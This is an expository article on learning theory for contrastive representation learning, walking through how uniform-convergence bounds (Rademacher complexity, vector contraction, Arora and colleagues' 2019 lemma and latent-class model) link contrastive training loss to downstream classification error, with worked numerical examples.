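# From contrastive training loss to downstream accuracy: what uniform-convergence bounds guarantee

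## What contrastive training minimises and what is wanted from it

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled data. The encoder turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector of d numbers called its representation. Training pulls the representations of similar inputs together and pushes those of random inputs apart. Similar inputs are easy to find, since they can be two altered copies of one photograph or two neighbouring sentences. Users then fit a simple classifier on top of the encoder to a labelled task, and judge the encoder by the classifier's accuracy rather than by how well it separates similar pairs from random ones.

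Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe contrastively trained encoders as general-purpose, meaning that an organisation trains one on large, mixed data and other people later adapt it to tasks nobody had planned for. Until those tasks are known, the training loss is often the main evidence of how well the encoder will perform on them, so it matters how much a low loss guarantees.

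Much of the theory starts from *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019), and the definitions below mostly follow that paper.

### The loss on one tuple

Write f for the encoder and suppose that no representation is longer than R. Training data come in tuples. A tuple holds an anchor x, a positive x⁺, which counts as similar to x, and k negatives x₁⁻, …, xₖ⁻, which are random draws from the data. The inner product of two representations serves as their similarity score, and each negative gives a margin:

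vᵢ = f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)

The margin is positive when the anchor scores higher with its positive than with negative i. Two functions are in common use for turning the k margins into a loss:

hinge loss: ℓ(v) = max{0, 1 + maxᵢ(−vᵢ)}

logistic loss: ℓ(v) = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−vᵢ))

The hinge loss depends only on the smallest margin and is zero once every margin is at least 1, whereas the logistic loss depends on all the margins and never reaches zero. With the natural logarithm, the logistic loss is the InfoNCE loss, the form most familiar from practice. Practitioners usually divide the similarity scores by a temperature T first, which many of the theorems leave out. Arora and colleagues take the logarithm to base 2, so that a single margin of zero gives a loss of exactly 1 under both definitions. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues,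 2023) uses the natural logarithm, as does the arithmetic here except where base 2 is specified.

In an example with d = 2, R = 1 and one negative, the representations are f(x) = (1, 0), f(x⁺) = (0.8, 0.6) and f(x⁻) = (0, 1). The positive scores 0.8 and the negative scores 0, so the margin is 0.8. The hinge loss is 0.2 and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.37, or 0.54 in base 2. A second negative at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.6 against the anchor, so its margin is 0.2. Adding it raises the hinge loss to 0.8 and the logistic loss to 0.82. With the first negative alone, a temperature of 0.1 would turn the margin of 0.8 into 8 and reduce the logistic loss to about 0.0003.

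An encoder that maps every input to the origin has hinge loss 1 and logistic loss log(1 + k), where k is the number of negatives. The logistic loss is 0.69 for k = 1 and 5.55 for k = 255, so raw logistic losses from runs with different k are not comparable.

### From the training loss to a labelled task

The contrastive risk C(f) is the expected loss of the encoder f on a fresh tuple. Nobody can compute this average over the whole data distribution, so training instead lowers the empirical contrastive risk Ĉ(f), the average loss on the n training tuples. The encoder that training selects is denoted f̂.

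A downstream task consists of some classes and labelled examples of them. The linear classifier W has one weight vector w_c for each class c and gives that class the score w_c·f(x), while the encoder f stays fixed. Its loss on an example x of class y is the same ℓ as before, applied to the margins w_y·f(x) − w_c·f(x) over the other classes c. The downstream risk D(f, W) is the expected loss. When the classifier picks a wrong class, at least one margin is zero or negative, so the hinge loss and the base-2 logistic loss are at least 1. With either loss, the downstream risk is therefore an upper bound on the error rate.

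A linear probe is a W trained with labels on the fixed encoder. The mean classifier skips this training and sets each w_c to μ_c, the average representation of class c. Most proofs use the mean classifier because its margin between classes y and c, f(x)·(μ_y − μ_c), is the contrastive margin with class averages in place of single examples. The best linear probe has a risk no higher than the mean classifier's, so an upper bound on the mean classifier's risk also holds for the best probe.

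The phrase "generalisation gap" can refer to at least three different quantities on the way from Ĉ to D. Suppose someone trains f̂ and then estimates a classifier Ŵ from a handful of labels, and let W_μ be the mean classifier with exact class averages. Then

D(f̂, Ŵ) = Ĉ(f̂) + [C(f̂) − Ĉ(f̂)] + [D(f̂, W_μ) − C(f̂)] + [D(f̂, Ŵ) − D(f̂, W_μ)]

This is an identity, since everything on the right cancels except D(f̂, Ŵ). The brackets hold, in order, the sampling gap, the surrogate gap and the error from fitting the classifier on few labels. If a, b and c are upper bounds on them, a chain of inequalities follows:

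D(f̂, Ŵ) ≤ D(f̂, W_μ) + c ≤ C(f̂) + b + c ≤ Ĉ(f̂) + a + b + c

Uniform convergence over the class of encoders supplies the last inequality, the one with a.

| Gap | What differs | What shrinks it | Source of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling gap (a) | Training tuples against all tuples, same loss | More tuples | Uniform convergence over encoders |
| Surrogate gap (b) | Contrastive loss against classification loss, both exact | No amount of data | Assumptions on how pairs relate to classes |
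| Label-fitting error (c) | Classifier from few labels against exact class averages | More labels | Ordinary supervised learning theory |

Most papers concentrate on one link. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), which studies the sampling gap, calls the relation to downstream classification an "orthogonal consideration". In *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine a and b in one bound, where downstream risk is at most the sum of contrastive risk, a multiple of what they call internal discrepancy, and a sampling term. Internal discrepancy is the average distance between the mean representation of an input's positives and the mean representation of its class.

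Their middle term cannot simply be dropped. Wang and colleagues construct data and an encoder whose contrastive risk is within any chosen ε of the lowest possible value, given enough dimensions, while every class average is exactly zero. The mean classifier then gives all classes the same score. In two dimensions, for example, an encoder could send half of class A to (1, 0) and half to (−1, 0), and half of class B to (0, 1) and half to (0, −1). Each input is then far from most random others, as the contrastive loss favours, but both class averages are at the origin. The risks in Wang and colleagues' construction are all exact expectations, so a larger training set would not change the result.

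The term b can be small under more favourable assumptions. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the downstream risk above and below by the contrastive risk when anchor and positive are independent draws from one hidden class. The bound in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) gains a correction term when the downstream examples of a class come from a different distribution than its training examples.

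The label-fitting error is the easiest of the three to measure. Arora and colleagues trained an encoder contrastively on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and computed the mean classifier first from all the labelled training images and then from only five per class. With five, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.6% on two-way tasks and from 79.4% to 75.7% on five-way tasks. On ten-way tasks built from Wikipedia sentences, it fell from 87.4% to 83.5%. Using only five labels per class therefore lowered accuracy by between one and four points in these tests, a modest drop that grew with the number of classes in the task.

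*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) reports a toy experiment on data from two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, one disc per class. A linear classifier always had 15 labelled points, while the unlabelled sample grew from 10 to 1,000. Accuracy rose with the size of the unlabelled sample when the representations came from VICReg, a relative of contrastive learning that aligns altered copies without using negatives, but not when they came from kernel principal component analysis, a classical compression method. More unlabelled data should bring either method closer to its own population optimum, but the optimum for kernel principal component analysis had little to do with the labels.

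### Why the training loss of the selected encoder is too low

Consider the sampling gap alone. Training selects f̂ because its loss on these n tuples is low, and part of that is luck. Let f* be the encoder in the class with the lowest contrastive risk, suppose that f̂ has the lowest empirical risk, and write E for the average over possible training samples. Then

E Ĉ(f̂) ≤ E Ĉ(f*) = C(f*) ≤ E C(f̂)

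The first step holds because no encoder has a lower training loss than f̂. The equality holds because f* does not depend on the sample, so its training loss equals its true risk on average. The last step holds because no encoder has a lower true risk than f*. The training loss of f̂ is therefore, on average, at most its true risk.

The effect occurs even with two encoders. Suppose both have contrastive risk 0.5, and each has a training loss of 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, independently of the other. The lower of the two losses is 0.4 three times out of four, so the encoder with the lower loss has an average training loss of 0.45, below its risk of 0.5. With ten such encoders, the lowest loss averages just over 0.4.

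In the extreme case, the training loss carries no information about performance on new inputs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of a classifier that stores the training labels and answers "1" to everything else. It has zero training error but, on their two-class problem, an error of one half on new points. For a contrastive version, suppose the class contains every function into the unit disc, no input occurs twice in the training tuples, and a fresh input practically never coincides with an old one. The class then contains an encoder that sends all training anchors and positives to (1, 0), all training negatives to (−1, 0), and every other input to the origin. Its training margins all equal 2, so its empirical hinge risk is 0, but its true hinge risk is 1, the same as for the encoder that maps everything to the origin.

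### One fixed encoder, and a whole class of them

For an encoder that someone fixes before looking at the sample, the gap is easy to control. Its losses on n independent tuples are independent random numbers with mean C(f). If they lie between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|Ĉ(f) − C(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/B²)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). When R = 1, every margin lies between −2 and 2, so the hinge loss lies between 0 and B = 3. For 10,000 tuples and δ = 0.05, the gap is then at most 0.041. This bound depends on the encoder only through B, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a linear map with the same B.

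Hoeffding's inequality holds for any single encoder chosen in advance, but it does not apply to f̂, which is chosen using the training sample. Each encoder has a small set of misleading samples, on which its training loss is far from its risk, and these sets differ between encoders. Because training looks for an encoder with a low loss on the one sample available, it tends to select an encoder for which that sample is misleading. For the memorising encoder above, the training loss and the risk differ by 1.

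The standard remedy is to bound the worst gap in the whole class, because the gap of f̂ can be no larger:

C(f̂) − Ĉ(f̂) ≤ sup_f |C(f) − Ĉ(f)|

Here sup, the supremum, is in effect the maximum over all encoders in the class. A bound on the right-hand side is a uniform-convergence bound. It holds for every encoder at once, so it applies even when training doesn't find the true minimum, as is usually the case in deep learning.

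For a class of m encoders, the probability that at least one has a gap of ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, and so at most 2m exp(−2nε²/B²). With a million encoders, the 0.041 of the earlier example becomes 0.089. The increase is mild because the bound on the gap depends on m only through its logarithm. But a neural network can represent infinitely many encoders, so the bound then needs a substitute for m.

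### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity is the usual substitute. Give each training tuple zᵢ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance. Write g_f(zᵢ) for the loss of encoder f on that tuple, and G for the class of all these loss functions. The empirical Rademacher complexity of G is

Rad(G) = E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g_f(zᵢ)

To compute Rad(G), for each draw of the signs we find the encoder whose losses agree with them best (high where the sign is plus, low where it is minus), then average that agreement over all draws. Because the signs are random, Rad(G) measures how well the class can fit noise.

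This example has two tuples, and each loss is either 0 or 1. Encoder A has losses (0, 1) on the two tuples and encoder B has losses (1, 0). The table gives the largest value of ½(σ₁g(z₁) + σ₂g(z₂)) over the two encoders for each draw of signs.

| Signs | A alone | A and B | All four loss patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| +, − | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| −, + | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| −, − | −½ | −½ | 0 |
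| Average = Rad(G) | 0 | ¼ | ½ |

A class with a single encoder has complexity zero, as it should, because there is no selection and Hoeffding's inequality suffices. A class that can produce every pattern of losses has complexity ½, the maximum for losses between 0 and 1.

The standard theorem, which Arora and colleagues take from a textbook as the first step of their proof, applies to n independent tuples and losses between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder f in the class satisfies

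C(f) ≤ Ĉ(f) + 2 Rad(G) + 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

Under this bound, the true risk is at most the sum of the empirical risk, twice the complexity, and a confidence term. For the hinge loss with R = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.12. In the last column of the table, twice the complexity is already 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds but gives no information.

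The factor 2 comes from what von Luxburg and Schölkopf call the ghost sample, an imagined second sample z₁′, …, zₙ′ from the same distribution, whose average loss replaces the unknown risk C(f). On average over both samples, the worst gap is at most the worst value of (1/n) Σᵢ (g_f(zᵢ′) − g_f(zᵢ)). Swapping zᵢ with zᵢ′ leaves the distribution unchanged and flips the sign of one term, so multiplying each term by a random sign σᵢ doesn't change the average. The sum then splits into two parts, one for each sample, and each contributes one Rademacher complexity. The confidence term accounts for the difference between the average over samples and the value on the actual sample, which is small because replacing one tuple changes any empirical risk by at most B/n.

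Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) also state in *Deep learning* that, conversely, the expected worst gap is at least half the Rademacher complexity (which they define with an absolute value around the sum), minus a term of order 1/√n. A class with a large Rademacher complexity therefore contains encoders whose training loss is misleading, and a better proof cannot rule them out. This result does not establish whether training selects one of them.

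The same authors split the excess risk of f̂ over the best encoder f* in a way that shows where each tool does its work:

C(f̂) − C(f*) = [C(f̂) − Ĉ(f̂)] + [Ĉ(f̂) − Ĉ(f*)] + [Ĉ(f*) − C(f*)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive when f̂ minimises the training loss. The last bracket concerns an encoder that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds it. Only the bound on the first bracket depends on the complexity of the class.

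Using this theorem to calculate a bound for a real encoder is difficult for two reasons. First, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that computing Rad(G) exactly would take one full minimisation for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, so theorists bound it from above, for instance through the sizes of the network's weights. Second, according to Bartlett and colleagues, classical uniform convergence cannot account for modern deep networks, which can fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well. A vacuous bound is therefore weak evidence against an encoder. PAC-Bayesian bounds are another way to prove the same step of the argument, and they cover a probability distribution over encoders instead of each encoder in the class.

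A further complication in contrastive learning is that G is a class of losses on tuples, and each loss involves k + 2 representations at once. The complexity we can hope to control is that of the encoders. Lei and colleagues relate the two complexities through the Lipschitz property of ℓ, which limits how fast the loss can change as its margins change. How a proof carries out this step determines how its bound depends on k.

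## The 2019 bound, first half: from sampled tuples to expected contrastive loss

Arora and colleagues bound the sampling gap in Lemma A.2 of their appendix. The lemma compares the contrastive risk of f̂, the encoder with the lowest average loss on n training tuples, with that of every other encoder f in the class F, and it doesn't involve labels or classifiers.

Suppose that the loss ℓ lies between 0 and B and is η-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the vector of k margins by a Euclidean distance t changes the loss by at most ηt. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training tuples, every f in F satisfies

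C(f̂) ≤ C(f) + O( ηR√k · Rad(F) + B√(log(1/δ)/n) )

The O hides a numerical constant, which the proof below makes explicit. Rad(F) is the complexity of the encoders themselves, as opposed to that of their losses. To define it, stack the representations of the k + 2 inputs in tuple zⱼ into one long vector f(zⱼ) of (k + 2)d numbers, and draw a separate random sign for each of those numbers:

Rad(F) = (1/n) E_σ sup_f Σⱼ σⱼ·f(zⱼ)

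Here σⱼ is a vector of (k + 2)d independent signs. The sum runs over n(k + 2) inputs but is divided only by n, the number of tuples, and this mismatch matters.

The hinge loss and the natural-log logistic loss both have η = 1. In base 2 the logistic loss is steeper by a factor of up to 1.44, which the O absorbs. The hinge loss is at most 1 + 2R². The logistic loss can reach log(1 + k·exp(2R²)), which Arora and colleagues write as O(R² + log k). The log k term is avoidable because, as Wang and colleagues calculate, the smallest and largest possible values of the logistic loss differ by at most 4R² for any k. With R = 1 and k = 256, for example, the loss lies between 3.57 and 7.55. Subtracting the smallest possible value from every loss doesn't change the differences between losses, so 4R² can serve as B.

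### One tuple is one data point

The Rademacher theorem of the previous section treats each whole tuple as a single data point. The inputs inside a tuple may depend on each other, as they must if the positive is to resemble the anchor, so long as different tuples are independent. With δ/2 in place of δ, the theorem gives, for every encoder at once,

C(f) ≤ Ĉ(f) + 2 Rad(G) + 3B√(log(4/δ)/(2n))

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, 2025) proves the general theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

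Positives and negatives enter this inequality only through g_f(z), the loss on tuple z. The proof therefore yields one error term for the whole tuple, with no separate terms for seeing only one positive per anchor or for using k negatives in place of the entire data distribution. A tuple with 256 negatives counts as one data point, just as a tuple with one negative does. Li and colleagues also use a Rademacher complexity over whole tuples, but only for the component of their bound that they call the outer error.

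### Removing the loss

Rad(G) measures how well the losses can fit random signs, while the lemma is about the encoders. When each function has a single number as its output, a standard contraction inequality connects the two: passing the outputs through an L-Lipschitz map multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most L. Here, however, the loss on a tuple depends on (k + 2)d numbers. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, extended the inequality to this case. If h turns a vector into a number and has Lipschitz constant L, then

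E_σ sup_f Σⱼ σⱼ h(f(zⱼ)) ≤ √2 · L · E_σ sup_f Σⱼ σⱼ·f(zⱼ)

On the left, each tuple has one random sign. On the right, each of its (k + 2)d coordinates has one.

The proof replaces the tuples one at a time. Fix the signs of all tuples except z, and let r(f) be the rest of the sum. The remaining sign is plus or minus with equal chance, and a different encoder may be best in each case, so the average over it is

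½ sup_{f, f′} [ h(f(z)) − h(f′(z)) + r(f) + r(f′) ]

By the Lipschitz property, the difference of the two h-values is at most L‖f(z) − f′(z)‖. Khintchine's inequality then turns this length back into random signs, because any vector v satisfies ‖v‖ ≤ √2 · E|σ·v|. (For v = (1, 1), the product σ·v is 2, 0, 0 or −2, with average absolute value 1, and the length of v is √2. The constant √2 therefore cannot be any smaller.) After this substitution the bracket contains the absolute value of √2·L·σ·(f(z) − f′(z)). The absolute value signs can go, since exchanging f and f′ reverses the sign of the difference and leaves r(f) + r(f′) as it was. What is left separates into a supremum over f and a supremum over f′. The two have the same average, because σ and −σ are equally likely. Their half-sum is

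E_σ sup_f [ √2 · L · σ·f(z) + r(f) ]

which is the original expression with h gone from one tuple. Doing the same for each tuple in turn proves the inequality.

The drawback is the large number of signs on the right, and a single sign per tuple would be preferable. Maurer considers such an inequality, with right-hand side K · L · E sup_f ‖Σⱼ σⱼ f(zⱼ)‖ for some universal constant K, and shows that it is false. In the counterexample, the n data points are perpendicular unit vectors, the functions are all the linear maps that never lengthen a vector, and h is the length of the output. For any draw of signs, one of these maps keeps the data points with a plus sign and sends the others to zero, so the left-hand side is at least the average number of plus signs, n/2. But a signed sum of n perpendicular unit vectors has length √n, so the right-hand side is at most K√n, which is less than n/2 once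 n exceeds 4K². No fixed K therefore works for every n.

### The Lipschitz constant

For a contrastive loss, h applies two maps in order. The first takes the k + 2 representations to the k margins, and the second, ℓ, takes the margins to the loss and has Lipschitz constant η. The first map's Lipschitz constant comes from its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Let a, p and qᵢ be the representations of the anchor, the positive and negative i. Margin i is a·(p − qᵢ), and its derivatives are as follows.

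| With respect to | Derivative of margin i | Largest squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor a | p − qᵢ | 4R² |
| Positive p | a | R² |
| Negative qᵢ | −a | R² |
| Any other negative | 0 | 0 |

The squared entries of the Jacobian sum to at most 6R² for one margin and at most 6kR² for all k margins. The square root of the total is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, which is at least the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector, so it bounds how fast the margins change at any point. The same bound applies between distant points, because the straight line between any two allowed sets of representations passes only through allowed sets. The map to the margins therefore has Lipschitz constant at most √(6k)·R, and the whole of h has L ≤ η√(6k)·R.

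In the previous section's two-negative example, a = (1, 0), p = (0.8, 0.6) and the negatives are (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). The squared entries sum to 2.8 for the first margin and 4 for the second, so the Frobenius norm is √6.8 ≈ 2.6, compared with a worst case of √12 ≈ 3.5.

Of the 6k in the worst case, the anchor accounts for 4k, the positive for k, and the k negatives together for k. The anchor and the positive contribute so much because they appear in every margin, while each negative appears in only one.

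Putting this L into Maurer's inequality gives

2 Rad(G) ≤ 2 · √2 · η√(6k)·R · Rad(F) = 4√3 · ηR√k · Rad(F)

and 4√3 is about 6.93.

### From the trained encoder to the best one

So far the argument bounds the risk of f̂ by its own training loss plus two error terms. To reach the lemma, we compare f̂ with f*, the encoder in F with the lowest contrastive risk. For this one fixed encoder, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives Ĉ(f*) ≤ C(f*) + B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Now write U for the uniform error, 4√3·ηR√k·Rad(F) + 3B√(log(4/δ)/(2n)). Then

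C(f̂) ≤ Ĉ(f̂) + U

≤ Ĉ(f*) + U

≤ C(f*) + U + B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The first line is the uniform bound. The second holds because no encoder has a lower training loss than f̂, and the third follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The first and third lines each fail with probability at most δ/2, so by the union bound the whole chain holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Since C(f*) ≤ C(f) for every f in F, this proves the lemma.

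Hoeffding's inequality makes the bound tighter here than in the version of the lemma that Wang and colleagues prove, which applies a two-sided uniform bound to both encoders and has twice the complexity term. This factor of two disappears in O notation, but it would matter when calculating the bound's numerical value.

Only the middle line depends on f̂ minimising the training loss exactly. If training stops at a loss within ε of the minimum, the chain holds with ε added to the right-hand side. For a deep network ε is generally unknown, so the comparison with f* is hard to use. The top line is unaffected because it is a uniform bound. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, makes the same point about a later set of uniform bounds.

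### Where the linear growth in k comes from

The lemma has an explicit factor of √k, but Rad(F) also grows with k. This growth is easy to calculate for a linear encoder. Let f(x) = Ax, where A is a matrix with d rows and Frobenius norm at most 1, and let every input have length 1. Every representation then has length at most 1, so R = 1.

Number all the input occurrences in the training tuples from 1 to N, where N = n(k + 2), and give occurrence j a vector σⱼ of d random signs. The sum inside Rad(F) is

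Σⱼ σⱼ·(Axⱼ) = ⟨A, S⟩, where S = Σⱼ σⱼxⱼᵀ

The angle brackets denote the entry-by-entry inner product of two matrices. The best A for a given draw of signs points in the same direction as S, and it achieves the value ‖S‖_F, the Frobenius norm of S. Each of the d rows of S is a sum of N unit vectors with random signs. The cross terms in its squared length average to zero, so the expected squared length is N. The expected value of ‖S‖_F is therefore at most √(dN), and

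Rad(F) ≤ √(dN)/n = √((k + 2)d/n)

Maurer gives the calculation for linear classes in general, and Wang and colleagues apply it to contrastive tuples. With η = R = 1, the complexity term in the lemma becomes

4√3 · √k · √((k + 2)d/n) ≈ 6.93 · √(k(k + 2)d/n)

For large k this grows like k√(d/n). One factor of √k comes from the Lipschitz constant of the margins, and the other comes from Rad(F), where each tuple contributes k + 2 inputs to the signed sum but the divisor is still n.

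Later papers describe Lemma A.2 of the 2019 paper in two ways that look inconsistent. One form has a factor of √k and leaves the complexity of the encoder class as a symbol, while the other substitutes the typical size of that complexity and is linear in k. Whiteley, who cites the paper under the name of its co-author Saunshi, mentions the explicit factor of √k. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) attributes a linear dependence on the number of negatives to the 2019 analysis. Lei and colleagues use both forms, with k√d/√n in one table and √k times an unexpanded complexity term in another.

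The √k from the Lipschitz constant is an artefact of treating the loss and the margins separately. Suppose the positive's representation moves a small distance t towards the anchor's. Every margin rises by up to Rt, so the vector of margins moves by up to √k·Rt in Euclidean length. If all we know about ℓ is that η = 1, the loss might change by that much. But raising every margin by the same amount s lowers the hinge or logistic loss by at most s, so the loss changes by no more than Rt. The vector of margins moves furthest when all the margins move together, whereas the loss is steepest when one margin dominates. The proof multiplies these two worst cases, although they cannot occur at once. Wang and colleagues differentiate the whole logistic loss at once and get a Lipschitz constant of √6·R, which does not depend on k. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin,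 2019) makes the general point that contraction based on Euclidean distance can be loose when a loss has more favourable Lipschitz properties. Lei and colleagues use those properties to reduce the dependence on k to logarithmic factors.

### The linear encoder in numbers

The table gives the complexity term for four values of k, with d = 128 and n = 1,000,000 tuples. The last column gives the number of tuples needed to reduce the term to 1.

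| k | Lipschitz constant √(6k) | Bound on Rad(F) | Complexity term | Tuples for a term of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 0.028 | 0.38 | 150,000 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 0.048 | 1.33 | 1.8 million |
| 256 | 39.2 | 0.182 | 20.1 | 406 million |

With one negative, the lemma gives a useful bound. For the hinge loss (B = 3) and δ = 0.05, the two confidence terms add 0.013 and 0.004. The trained encoder's contrastive risk is then within about 0.15 of the best in the class, with 95% confidence. Most of this 0.15 comes from covering every encoder in the class, since for a single encoder fixed in advance the gap between training loss and risk would be at most 0.004. The calculation does not involve the input dimension, so an encoder for images with a million pixels would have the same bound, provided that the inputs and the matrix have the same norms.

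The bound quickly stops being useful as k grows. The zero matrix belongs to the class and has a hinge risk of exactly 1 without any training. From k = 12, the complexity term alone exceeds 1, so the lemma can no longer guarantee that the trained encoder beats the zero matrix, even if the best encoder had zero risk. From k = 38, the term exceeds the hinge loss's maximum of 3, and the bound is vacuous. At k = 256, the term is nearly seven times that maximum.

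None of this is evidence that training with 256 negatives generalises badly. Lei and colleagues illustrate the gap between the bound and practice with a well-known method for images that used 65,536 negatives per anchor. The 2019 bound would require on the order of 65,536²·d tuples for this method. With d = 128, that is about 550 billion before numerical constants.

The linear class is also a fairly favorable case for the bound. Lei and colleagues' estimate for a deep network has the same √d, but it also includes the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices and a factor of the square root of the depth. Unless those norms are small, their product makes the complexity term even larger.

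### What the proof assumes

Independence between tuples is the hardest assumption to meet. A million independent tuples with 256 negatives each would require 258 million separately drawn inputs. Practitioners reuse the same examples in many tuples. Arora and colleagues did so in their experiments, where groups of similar examples served as negatives for one another. Tuples that share examples are not independent, so Lemma A.2 does not cover them.

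Bounded representations are easier to ensure. The proof requires the radius R to bound both the Jacobian and the loss. If an encoder produces vectors longer than R, Lei and colleagues suggest moving each one to the nearest point in the ball of radius R. This never increases the distance between two vectors, and their complexity argument still holds without changes.

A small temperature, though, has the same effect as a large radius. Whiteley notes that the 2019 and 2023 analyses have no explicit temperature but allow any radius R. Dividing the similarity scores by T is equivalent to dividing every representation by √T, which replaces R with R/√T. Rad(F) also grows by a factor of 1/√T, so the complexity term grows by a factor of 1/T. Whiteley gives 0.07 to 0.5 as the usual range for T, which multiplies the complexity term by between 2 and 14. In the linear example with one negative, T = 0.1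 raises the term from 0.14 to 1.4, again above the risk of the zero matrix.

The list does not include latent classes. Whiteley observes that the complexity analysis depends very little on the assumption that anchor and positive come from the same class. The Rademacher theorem requires independent tuples, but the negatives within a tuple need not be independent of each other. The step from losses to encoders holds for any fixed set of tuples. If each anchor were paired with a random positive, Lemma A.2 would hold with the same constants, and the training loss would estimate the resulting contrastive risk just as reliably, although that risk would be unrelated to classes.

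## The 2019 bound, second half: from contrastive loss to classification error

Arora and colleagues connect contrastive risk to classification error through an assumption about where similar pairs come from. Given this assumption, the rest of the proof takes a few lines.

### The latent-class model

The model assumes a set of latent classes. Each class c has a probability ρ(c) and its own distribution over inputs, which can have any shape. An anchor and its positive are two independent draws from the same class, which is sampled from ρ. A negative is a draw from a class sampled independently from the same ρ. Classes may overlap, so a photograph of a dog beside a tree can come from either "dog" or "tree".

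A two-way downstream task consists of two different latent classes, drawn with probability proportional to the product of their probabilities. Both labels are equally likely, and the labelled examples of a class follow the same distribution as its unlabelled ones. D_μ(f) denotes the downstream risk of the mean classifier, averaged over these tasks.

The model assumes that an anchor and its positive are independent given their class. Two crops of one photograph violate this assumption if the class is "dog", since both show the same dog, although *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) considers the assumption plausible for much finer classes. The model also assumes that the downstream classes are the latent classes, so it does not cover tasks that divide the data differently.

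### From random examples to class averages

The proof relies on Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input. The hinge and logistic losses are both convex. For example, margins of 0 and 2 give hinge losses of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while the hinge loss at the average margin of 1 is 0.

Take one negative, and let c⁺ be the class of the anchor and positive and c⁻ the class of the negative. Hold the anchor and both classes fixed, and average over the positive and the negative inside the loss:

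C(f) = E ℓ( f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) )

≥ E ℓ( f(x)·(μ_{c⁺} − μ_{c⁻}) )

= (1 − τ) D_μ(f) + τ ℓ(0)

The second line contains the mean classifier's margin. This step uses independence, which makes the average representation of the positives equal to μ_{c⁺} for every anchor in the class. Without independence, that average can differ from μ_{c⁺}, and the bound needs an extra term such as Wang and colleagues' internal discrepancy.

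The last line separates two cases. With probability 1 − τ the two classes differ and form a two-way task. With probability τ, the sum of all the ρ(c)², they coincide. Arora and colleagues call this a class collision, and the margin is then zero. Since ℓ(0) = 1 for the hinge loss and the base-2 logistic loss, rearranging gives

D_μ(f) ≤ (C(f) − τ)/(1 − τ)

With 100 equally likely classes, τ is 0.01, and a contrastive risk of 0.30 gives a bound of 0.29/0.99 ≈ 0.29. The mean classifier's error rate, averaged over two-way tasks, is therefore at most 29%. Individual tasks can be worse, because an average loss of 0.29 allows up to 29% of the 4,950 pairs of classes to have a loss of 1 or more.

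The surrogate gap D_μ(f) − C(f) is at most −τ(1 − C(f))/(1 − τ). This is never positive when C(f) ≤ 1, that is, when the encoder does at least as well as one that maps everything to the origin. In that case, contrastive risk is an upper bound on downstream risk within the latent-class model.

Lemma A.2 provides the last step. Its error terms came to about 0.15 in the previous section's linear example with one negative. If the best contrastive risk in the class were 0.30, the trained encoder's contrastive risk would be at most 0.45, and so would the mean classifier's average error. That is only slightly better than the 0.50 error of guessing. With unlimited tuples, the guarantee would improve to 0.29.

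### Class collision and within-class spread

The bound is useful only if some encoder in the class has a low contrastive risk, and collisions limit how low that risk can go. Jensen's inequality gives C(f) ≥ τ for every encoder. With two equally likely classes, half of all negatives come from the anchor's own class, so the contrastive risk cannot fall below 0.5 even for an encoder that separates the classes perfectly. A contrastive risk of 0.60 therefore gives a downstream bound of 0.20 with two equally likely classes, but 0.60 with a hundred.

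Many encoders are far above this floor. Let C_same(f) be the expected loss when the negative collides with the anchor's class, and C_diff(f) the expected loss when it does not. Then

C(f) = τ C_same(f) + (1 − τ) C_diff(f)

and the Jensen bound becomes

D_μ(f) ≤ C_diff(f) + (τ/(1 − τ)) (C_same(f) − 1)

The last bracket is never negative, and it is large when representations vary a lot within a class. Arora and colleagues measure this variation with the within-class spread s(f). For each class, they multiply the largest standard deviation of f(x) in any direction by the average length of f(x). They then average these products over classes, weighting each class by its share of the collisions, which is proportional to ρ(c)².

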